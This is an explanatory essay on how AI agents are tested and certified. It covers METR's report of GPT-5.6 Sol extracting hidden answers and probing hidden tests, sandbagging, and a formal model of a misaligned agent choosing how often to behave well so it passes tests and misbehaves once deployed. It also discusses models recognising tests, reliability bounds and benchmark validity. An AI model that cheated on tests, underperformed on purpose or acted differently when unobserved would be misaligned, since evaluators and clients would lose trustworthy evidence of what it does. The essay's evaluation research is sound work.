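These tests assume that a model passes only by doing the task. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which that assumption failed (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold.

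The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a problem. A client would want to count them as failures, because a real tax return does not come with a hidden answer to copy. But cheating doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that it could have, with no better evidence. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

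METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The tendency to cheat, which is a propensity, had distorted a test of capability. More attempts would not have fixed this, since they would have included more cheating. Tasks better protected against cheating might have fixed it. Different instructions might have too, because METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts also affect how often a model cheats.

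### Testing what an agent tends to do

In a propensity evaluation, evaluators look for behaviour such as cheating. They start by writing a scenario that gives the agent a real choice. In the earlier bookkeeping example, the agent can report the gap in the ledger or hide it, and the deadline gives it a reason to hide it. The accounts should be simple enough for the agent to find the gap, or the evaluators will mistake a failure to find it for dishonesty.

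Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that existing tests often ask a model what it would do instead of putting it in a situation with consequences. They add that many tests confuse propensity with capability and reduce behaviour to one average that depends on the mix of situations tested.

Evaluators have to build a small imitation of the workplace to observe an agent's conduct. The agent might get a copy of an accounting package filled with invented transactions, and an email account where a second language model plays the manager. When the agent posts an entry or sends a message, the simulated tools respond as the real ones would, but no money moves. The UK AI Security Institute's case study on sabotage, which a later section describes, also used simulated work. The agent may recognise that it is being tested if the imitation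 is poor.

The evaluators then run the scenario many times, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and may behave differently each time. Running versions that differ in one detail also helps. If the agent invents an entry in 6% of runs with the deadline and 1% without it, the deadline probably has an effect that a single rate for "dishonesty" would hide.

Evaluating an agent requires reading its transcripts, the records of everything it wrote and did. When there are thousands of runs, evaluators usually have another language model grade the transcripts against a written standard. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because it may favour output like its own.

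Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent invents an entry in 10 of 1,000 runs. A grader that catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will flag about 29 runs, about 20 of which contain no invented entry. If the evaluators didn't check the flagged runs by hand, they would report a rate nearly three times too high. They should also read a sample of the runs that the grader passed, to look for cases it missed. METR uses a similar procedure to find cheating in its capability tests, in which language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs and several people then review them.

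### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

More ability is never a disadvantage in a capability test, but an agent can have too much of a propensity such as caution. A bookkeeping agent that never reports a discrepancy is dangerous, while one that stops work over every rounding difference of a penny is useless. The best level of caution lies between these extremes and depends on the task.

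Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built this into a statistical model of test items. It extends item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In the extended model, each item has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. A model is likely to pass the item if its propensity x lies between them:

P(pass) = σ(k(x − b₁)) × σ(k(b₂ − x)) / σ(kw)²

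The function σ is the S-shaped curve used for the time horizon. The first factor falls towards zero when the tendency is too weak for the item, and the second falls towards zero when the tendency is too strong. Dividing by σ(kw)², where w = (b₂ − b₁)/2 is half the width of the interval, makes the probability exactly 1 at the midpoint. The steepness is k = c + e^(1/w) − 1, where c is a basic slope. The curve is therefore steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability at each limit close to one half.

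One test item offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the correct answer is the $30 gamble. Here x is risk aversion, positive for caution and negative for recklessness, and the item's limits are −3 and 1. Only an extremely reckless model would take the $500 gamble, but even a slightly cautious one might take the certain $10.

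With c = 1, the half-width is 2 and k = e^(1/2) = 1.65. The denominator is σ(3.30)² = 0.93. For a neutral model, x is 0 and the calculation runs:

P(pass) = σ(1.65 × 3) × σ(1.65 × 1) / 0.93 = 0.993 × 0.839 / 0.93 = 0.90

A model at 1, the upper limit, passes 54% of the time, and a more cautious one at 2 passes 17% of the time. The curve reaches 100% at −1 because the formula places the peak midway between the limits. A slightly reckless model therefore does better than a neutral one, which is a little odd for a question where the neutral answer is correct. In practice, evaluators use hundreds of items with different limits and look for the value of x that makes the whole pattern of passes and failures most probable. A model that passes most items with an upper limit of 1 and fails most with an upper limit of 0 probably has an x between 0 and 1.

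The ordinary capability model is a special case. If too much of the quality can never hurt, b₂ is infinite. The second factor and the denominator then both become 1 and k becomes c, which leaves:

P(pass) = σ(c(x − b₁))

This formula has the same form as METR's curve, with log h as the agent's level, log t as the task's difficulty and β as the slope. For the gambling item, it would wrongly give a very cautious model at x = 2 a 99% chance of passing, while the two-sided formula gives 17%.

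### What the propensity experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve language models on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). The questions were easy and multiple-choice, so that wrong answers would reflect bias more than lack of ability. The researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model, assign the limits for each question using written rubrics. They then instructed each model to adopt seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3, and also tested it with no instruction.

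The measured level of a propensity closely followed the instructed level, with a correlation of at least 0.9, in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Eight of the eleven exceptions involved introversion. Without instructions, the models differed noticeably. On risk aversion, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78.

Measuring a tendency is useful to a client only if the measurement predicts behaviour elsewhere. The researchers tested this with questions that each came with a passage of text. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passage. The researchers trained one program to predict each model's successes from the abilities that a question required, and another that also used the question's limits for ultracrepidarianism. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success would get a higher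 predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models were told to be neutral, adding the propensity raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689.

They also tried six existing benchmarks, including questions from American law school and college entrance tests. Adding propensities made practically no difference when the prediction program had seen other questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks it had not seen, adding them raised the score by 0.019 on average, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models.

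The results suggest that propensities carry some information that capability scores leave out, but the gains are small. A preference stated in a multiple-choice answer is also very different from behaviour during a long task with real tools. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but left such tasks for later work. Evaluators could in principle also apply the formula to graded transcripts, if they could agree on the limits for each scenario.

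A follow-up this month suggests that agreeing on limits is difficult. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released 8,376 scenario questions covering 28 propensities, from conscientiousness to the need for power. One language model wrote the questions to fit chosen limits, and another rated the limits for each question without seeing the chosen ones. The two sets of limits matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 6.2% of questions matched exactly.

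Close agreement between the two models would not have proved the limits right, because both used the same rubrics and there is no independent correct answer. Romero and colleagues also did not estimate the propensities of any AI system. The battery gives evaluators common material, but nobody could yet use it to certify an agent.

### Two opposite uses of a capability score

A high score on useful work can qualify an agent for a job, and a low score on a harmful task, such as helping to design a weapon, can clear it of that danger. Carro and colleagues note that organisations adopting AI want to know whether a system can automate a task, while developers and regulators want to know whether it is safe to deploy.

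METR's time horizon has mainly been used to support judgments that a model is low-risk. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk advance on earlier ones, both for automating AI research and for copying itself without permission. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon estimate was too uncertain to rely on. METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks.

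A client hiring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be prudent to plan for the low end of the margin of error, a horizon of 75 minutes, while a regulator worried about what it might do should plan for the high end, 350 minutes. Whether a scoring choice is cautious also depends on the purpose. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure protects a client from paying for work the model cannot do honestly, but it could lead a regulator to underestimate what the model can do.

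A developer gains from a score that is too high if it wants its agent to qualify for a job, and from one that is too low if it wants clearance. To raise the score, it might train the model on the test questions or report only the best of several attempts. Lowering the score is simpler, because the developer can give the model a clumsy scaffold, stop it early or make little effort to improve its performance. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also lowers the score.

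A model is cleared if it scores low. In Bayes' rule, s is the share of harmless models that score low, and f is the share of dangerous models that do. Suppose s is 95%. If poor elicitation lets half the dangerous models score low as well, s/f is only 1.9, and a pass is weak evidence of safety. If thorough elicitation cuts that share to 10%, s/f is 9.5. Extra effort by the evaluators can therefore make a pass much stronger evidence of safety, but the developer has strong commercial reasons to prefer the quick test.

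This incentive is weaker when the dangerous skill is also what the company sells. A company can't easily tell regulators that its programming agent is bad at programming while advertising the opposite to clients. But few customers want an agent's help with pathogens, so a low score on that skill wouldn't hurt sales.

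## What can repeated testing of a fixed model show that an examination of a person cannot?

Evaluators can run the same test thousands of times on a model with fixed weights, starting every run in exactly the same state, with no memory of earlier runs. No examiner can do this with a person. A law graduate who sits the same paper twice remembers the questions, and may be more tired or better prepared the second time.

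### Restarting, copying and changing one detail

If the client uses the certified version of a model, the weights that do the work are the same ones that passed the test. A surgeon who passed her examinations 20 years ago, by contrast, has since learned a lot and perhaps forgotten some of it. One test result also applies to every identical copy of the model, whereas a human credential shows only that a practitioner belongs to a group, whose members may differ as much as New York's certified teachers did.

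Evaluators can also change one detail between runs, like the bookkeeping agent's deadline, which is much harder with a person. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an agent treats loan applicants differently because of their names. It can run the same application 1,000 times under one name and 1,000 times under another. If the agent refuses 40 of the first group and 60 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25. A human loan officer would notice the repetition within a few files. Even if she didn't, 20 decisions under each name would produce about one refusal in each group, far too few to reveal a difference.

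A professional examination has to suit all the candidate's future clients, but a client can test an agent on the client's own work, such as last year's invoices. Developers can do something similar on a larger scale by simulating deployment before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the subset of these cases where methods could be compared, simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Simulation was less useful for small changes, where its prediction of the new rate was more accurate than assuming no change in only three of nine categories.

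Resetting may also help against an agent that wants to pass the test and misbehave afterwards. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model an agent that chooses between a good action and a bad one in each of N tests and then, if it passes, in the real task. The agent does not remember earlier rounds and cannot tell the tests from the real task, so it has to take the good action with the same probability γ every time.

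Suppose the client deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in all N tests. A misaligned agent gains 1 if it takes the bad action in real use, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if the client rejects it. If it takes the good action with probability γ in both tests and real use, its expected payoff is γ^N × (1 − 2γ), which is highest when γ = N/(2(N + 1)). With one test, it chooses γ = 1/4 and passes 25% of the time. With three tests it passes about 5% of the time, and with ten about 0.04%, while an agent that shares the client's aims always passes.

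No examiner could put a person in this position, because people remember passing. However, the result depends on the agent being unsure whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test is worthless if the agent knows. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise notes that testing in simulated environments relies on agents being unable to recognise them, an assumption that later evidence challenges.

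### What a clean record proves

Surgeons sometimes report that they have performed an operation many times without a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n such operations, the risk of that complication could still be as high as 3/n, for n above 30. The same rule applies to an agent that completes n test runs without a failure.

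If the agent fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing all n without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million cases. A surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a death can claim only that her death rate is probably below about 6%.

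If a model fails a few of its test runs, testers need a more general method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful outputs. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

A client may care more about the next batch of work than about a bound on p. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. If we count runs instead of hours, an agent with 3,000 clean runs has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 cleanly, and about a 0.3% chance of completing the next million cleanly.

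When tests are easy to repeat, developers can also mislead clients more easily. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If its developer runs 20 such batches, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the developer could publish only that batch. The 3/n rule is therefore valid only if evaluators fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch.

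### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. Suppose evaluators give an agent 30 tasks 100 times each and see no failures in the 3,000 runs. If failure depends on the task, the repeats show only that the agent can do those 30 tasks. The rule then applies to 30 trials, so the agent might still fail on up to about 10% of tasks. This is a realistic concern because GPT-5's results on many of METR's tasks were all-or-nothing.

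Test cases also have to match real use in kind and in proportion, and later evidence on job performance casts doubt on whether they do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators can correct for a mismatch if they know its size. If urgent cases make up 10% of the test but only 1% of real work, evaluators count each failure on an urgent case as a tenth of a failure. A client who doesn't know the real proportions cannot make this correction.

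The rule also depends on the agent behaving the same way after the test. Later evidence gives reason to doubt this too, because developers update models and some models can tell when they are being tested.

Finally, the grader has to detect failures. If it misses a fifth of them at random, 3,000 runs with no detected failure put the upper bound on the true failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If it cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, no number of runs will bound the rate of that kind. This is a serious problem for credence goods such as tax opinions.

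Evaluators may not know which failures to look for, so Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that no earlier session contained. Their method is related to the Good-Turing estimate, which estimates this probability by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 50 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has about a 5% chance of showing a new kind. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often evaluators check it, so a developer can stop testing as soon as the result is good enough.

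Li and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,000 real coding sessions, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. With perfect labels, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. About the same number of runs without a failure would bound an agent's failure rate at 0.1%. When they combined a cheap, imperfect grader with spot checks, they needed only 896 correct labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

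Restarting the agent can also make a test unlike real use. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, evaluators may split the task into milestones and start the agent separately at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers ten failed attempts at each of four milestones. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a mistake, they support that claim for only 10 attempts, because the agent then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row.

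Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the evaluators' prepared starting points. The test does not check this assumption.

### Failures too rare to test for

Software engineers encountered the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

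In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

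Many AI agents are easier to test than flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli found that testing a slow system can be feasible if each test runs much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. An agent that prepares tax returns is closer to this case, since each client needs one return a year and evaluators can run many copies of the agent at once.

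Cost is then the main obstacle. By the 3/n rule, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, and bounding it at one in a billion takes 3 billion. At 10 cents a run, the first test would cost $300,000 and the second $300 million, not including the cost of checking the answers. Butler and Finelli point out that checking often takes longer than running the program.

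Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the common faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th recorded failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Other evidence, such as a developer's good record with earlier products, could justify more confidence than testing alone, but it would have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. She can reach that conclusion only if she essentially believed it before the test.

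Evaluators can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to occur. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where the failure is more common and then corrects for the difference. If an altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Examiners can't do this with a person, because they can't calculate how likely the person was to give a particular answer. But evaluators must specify the prompt and the failure in advance, so the estimate doesn't cover failures they haven't thought of. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that attacks and unfamiliar inputs can make rare failures much more common in use.

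Examinations of people cannot rule out one-in-a-million disasters either, so this limit is not a reason to prefer credentials. But the limit matters more for AI agents because a single model may handle far more cases than any person could. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers a scenario with more than a billion users running agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times.

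### When every copy has the same fault

In the invented example used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, a provider that passed the test had a 75% chance of being good. If the examiner's mistakes are independent, a firm that hires 100 people who passed will get about 75 good ones, and almost always between 60 and 90. If the firm instead deploys 100 copies of one model that passed, there is a 75% chance that all of them are good and a 25% chance that none are.

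The expected number of good providers is 75 in both cases, but the risks are very different. A firm can supervise or replace 25 weak employees while the other 75 keep working. If the model's certificate is wrong, every copy is weak and the firm has no good providers to rely on. If its competitors use the same model, its clients cannot avoid the fault by switching firms.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss 5% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of tumours will be missed by both. Two copies of a model looking at the same scan differ only through randomness in their output. If the first copy's mistake comes from the weights, the second will usually repeat it.

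Using models from different developers should help, but probably less than this arithmetic suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. The same is presumably true of human specialists, who also find some cases harder than others and may have learned from the same textbooks, although they don't share every error, as identical copies of a model can.

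One advantage of uniformity after release is that every copy's errors are evidence about the same model. An accountant who mishandles one return in 1,000 and prepares 50 a year will usually make no errors in a year. A thousand copies of an agent with the same error rate and workload would make about 50. If clients can recognise the errors and someone collects their reports, the developer can find the fault and correct it in every copy, although the old certificate would not cover the corrected version.

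## Does passing a test predict performance on the job?

Evaluators can repeat a test many times and still learn only how an agent does on that test, but the client wants to know how it will do the client's work. Repetition does not improve construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that shows 72 kg every morning can still be off by 5 kg.

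Professional examiners have had decades to refine their tests by watching how people perform, but that evidence may not apply to models. Researchers found large gaps when they compared exam results with the models' performance on patient records, or with the decisions of people using the models. Tests that are cheap to run predict models' scores on harder tests fairly well, but that doesn't show that they predict performance on the job.

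### What an examination leaves to training

In an OECD chapter on testing AI with occupational examinations, Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe how examiners build these tests. American examiners survey practitioners about the main activities of their profession and the knowledge these require, then write a blueprint that gives each topic a weight. German examination offices consult industry and use a similar blueprint. Both procedures aim for content validity, meaning that the questions cover the work in the right proportions. American examiners appear to put less effort into criterion validity, which is whether marks agree with an outside measure such as later performance.

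Even careful examiners leave many skills untested. Staneva and colleagues cite a review of German vocational training in which 60% of the assessment instruments targeted skills specific to the occupation. Only 24% assessed general skills such as writing and mathematics, and 9% assessed social skills such as communication. These gaps do little harm when the candidates are people, who usually pick up the missing skills elsewhere. German apprentices work in a company before they take the final examination, and many occupations also require experience or a medical record.

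A client can infer something from a person's exam result about skills the exam did not test. Suppose 60 of 100 medical students pass a written paper, and 48 of those 60 also notice when a patient's history lacks something important. Of the 40 who fail, only 8 notice. Choosing a student who passed raises the chance of getting one who notices from 56% to 80%, even though the paper did not test this skill, because the students learned both the tested material and how to notice such gaps during their time on the wards.

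Suppose 100 models learned their medicine from text, and 90 of them pass. If noticing depends on some other part of their training, it may be equally common among those that pass and those that fail, say 30% in each group. The test would still measure knowledge as well as it did before, but its s/f for noticing would be 1 instead of about 3, so a pass would be no evidence that a model notices.

These figures are invented, but the worry is standard. Staneva and colleagues write that a link between success on one task and a broad underlying ability "cannot be assumed for machines". They prefer to test AI on parts of the job. One of their examples, from a German examination for office assistants, is to analyse customer complaints from files in several folders and then email a manager with proposed solutions. Sackett and colleagues found that even for people, samples of the work predict job performance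 somewhat better than general signs of ability do, and the case for using samples is stronger with a model. Success on one complex task is still weak evidence of success on the next, because each requires a different mix of skills.

### When the same mark means something else

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined group of people, and the marks have their usual meaning only within that group. The standard model of an answer to question i is:

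X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the candidate's true level of the trait, α_i is a baseline for the question, λ_i sets how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. A test has measurement invariance if candidates with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, marks from the two groups are not comparable.

For example, suppose people with legal ability ξ score 40 + 10ξ on a law exam, ignoring noise, while models score 70 + 10ξ because they were trained on a lot of legal text. A mark of 80 then means a ξ of 4 in a person and 1 in a model. If λ, which is 10 here for both, were also smaller for models, large differences in legal ability between models would produce only small differences in their marks.

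Statisticians can check for this by estimating α and λ separately for people and models. Sühr and colleagues report that language models' answers to personality questionnaires do not vary in the same pattern as people's. They also cite a 2026 study in which models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour on practical tasks. Personality and attitudes differ greatly from knowledge of tax law, so these results are only suggestive for professional examinations.

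A test that lacks measurement invariance, and so may not measure the same trait in models as in people, could still be useful for choosing between models if its marks predict good work. But the examiners would need evidence from models at work to decide what mark is good enough. They could not use the human pass mark, which is what makes the bar examination or the medical boards attractive as a ready-made certificate.

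### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Examination is scored out of 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4's reported score was 298. In a separate paper it scored 297, which was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024).

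Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documentation for the percentile. The closest match was a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the examination in February have already failed it in July. The median February candidate scored about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

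| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The researchers who first reported the result reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*. A licence requires only a pass, so the percentile hardly matters. The gap between GPT-4's multiple-choice and essay scores is more interesting. It outscored two-thirds of the people who passed on multiple choice, but did worse than most of them on essays, which are closer to what lawyers do. The same legal education prepares people for both halves, so a gap this large is presumably uncommon among them. This fits the suspicion that a model can have one skill but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. The evidence is weak, because Martínez reproduced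 the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the original researchers graded the essays.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a model that writes better essays would close that gap, but some of Martínez's other objections would also apply to its successors. The examination covers general law rather than the law of any American jurisdiction, and practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions. People also take it without books, while a model trained on a vast amount of text in effect has them.

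### Exam questions and matching patients

Doctors' records allow a more direct check, because they show what a doctor decided in a case like the one in the question. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched a large academic hospital's records for ten patients whose doctors had written the same drug or diagnosis in their plan. They then compared seven models' accuracy on the questions and on the patients:

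| Model | MedQA questions | Patient cases | Cases whose question the model got right | Cases whose question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

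The last column is calculated from the others and does not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes that the MedQA scores cover the same questions as the patient cases. For GPT-4, 0.28 = 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.29 × β, so β = 0.26.

Alaa and colleagues compared the third column of percentages with the second and concluded that a correct answer hardly raised a model's accuracy on matching patients. This is right for GPT-4, but it understates the difference for some of the other models, because the overall figure already includes the cases whose questions the model got right. PMY MedLlama was correct for 45% of the matching patients when it had answered the question correctly, and for 9% when it had not, so the questions measured something relevant to patients. But even after a correct answer, no model was correct for more than 56% of the matching patients.

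A client choosing between models needs to know whether the one that scores higher on the exam is also better with patients. Validity coefficients in personnel selection measure the same relationship for people, so the two can be compared. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam score and accuracy on patients is −0.06, compared with 0.40 for job knowledge tests in people. With only seven models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, which is far too wide to settle the question and includes every coefficient quoted earlier for people. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer when shown real notes, raises the correlation to 0.18. A study would need more than 20 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from zero.

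The drop in accuracy probably has several causes. MedQA questions come with a list of possible answers, unlike real cases, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers lengthened the list. The questions include only the information a candidate needs, while the hospital notes mention many more medical concepts, most of them irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

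Part of the gap may come from the experiment itself. Two patients on the same drug can differ in every other respect, and a model that suggested a reasonable alternative to the doctor's choice might have been marked wrong. Alaa and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. But the work does show that a hospital can check an exam against its own records without sharing them.

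### When members of the public ask the questions

Exam writers choose the relevant facts and state them clearly, but a person who feels ill may not know which facts are relevant. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that measured how much this difference matters, with 1,298 participants chosen to represent UK adults.

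The language models in one study did well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than a control group. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. The control group relied on their usual methods, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

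The researchers found that participants often did not know what to tell the model, that small changes in wording led to very different answers, and that participants struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. To see how these problems combine, suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts, which is all an examination measures, and 30% of the time when a crucial fact is missing. If users supply that fact half the time, the model is right in 62.5% of conversations. If users then follow correct advice 70% of the time, only about 44% end up with the right answer.

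The trial is good evidence because it randomly assigned who used a model and measured people's decisions rather than the model's text. However, its participants were acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than any script contains and has more reason to read the reply carefully. A model that asked better follow-up questions might also have done better. Doctors and accountants routinely ask for missing information, and a test question that already contains every relevant fact cannot show whether a model would do the same.

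Evaluators could have the AI talk to a simulated patient, which costs less than recruiting volunteers. Alaa and colleagues mention an evaluation built this way, and point out that a simulation is another constructed test. It would predict performance in real consultations only if simulated patients leave out the same information that real patients do. Bean and colleagues want developers to test with diverse, real users before release, as drug companies do in clinical trials.

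### Leaked questions, wrong answers and missing topics

A test can also overstate an agent's ability if the questions and answers were in the model's training data, because the model may reproduce the answers from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 20% of those in the test. It will score 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6).

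Wrong answer keys lower the score of an agent that has memorised nothing. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, an agent that answers 60% correctly will score 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. With memorisation and a faulty key together, the score would be about 63%, which is close to the true figure only by accident. A faulty key also limits how high an agent can score without memorising answers, so one that scores 97% on a test where a tenth of the official answers are wrong has probably seen some of those answers before.

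SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair. The Decoder reports, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. An agent may therefore fail a problem because the test is faulty, or pass one because it remembers the solution.

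New questions prevent contamination, and checking the answer key by hand removes errors, but neither helps if the questions cover too little of the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

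Such gaps are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. The exact percentages call for some caution because the review stops at 2024 and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

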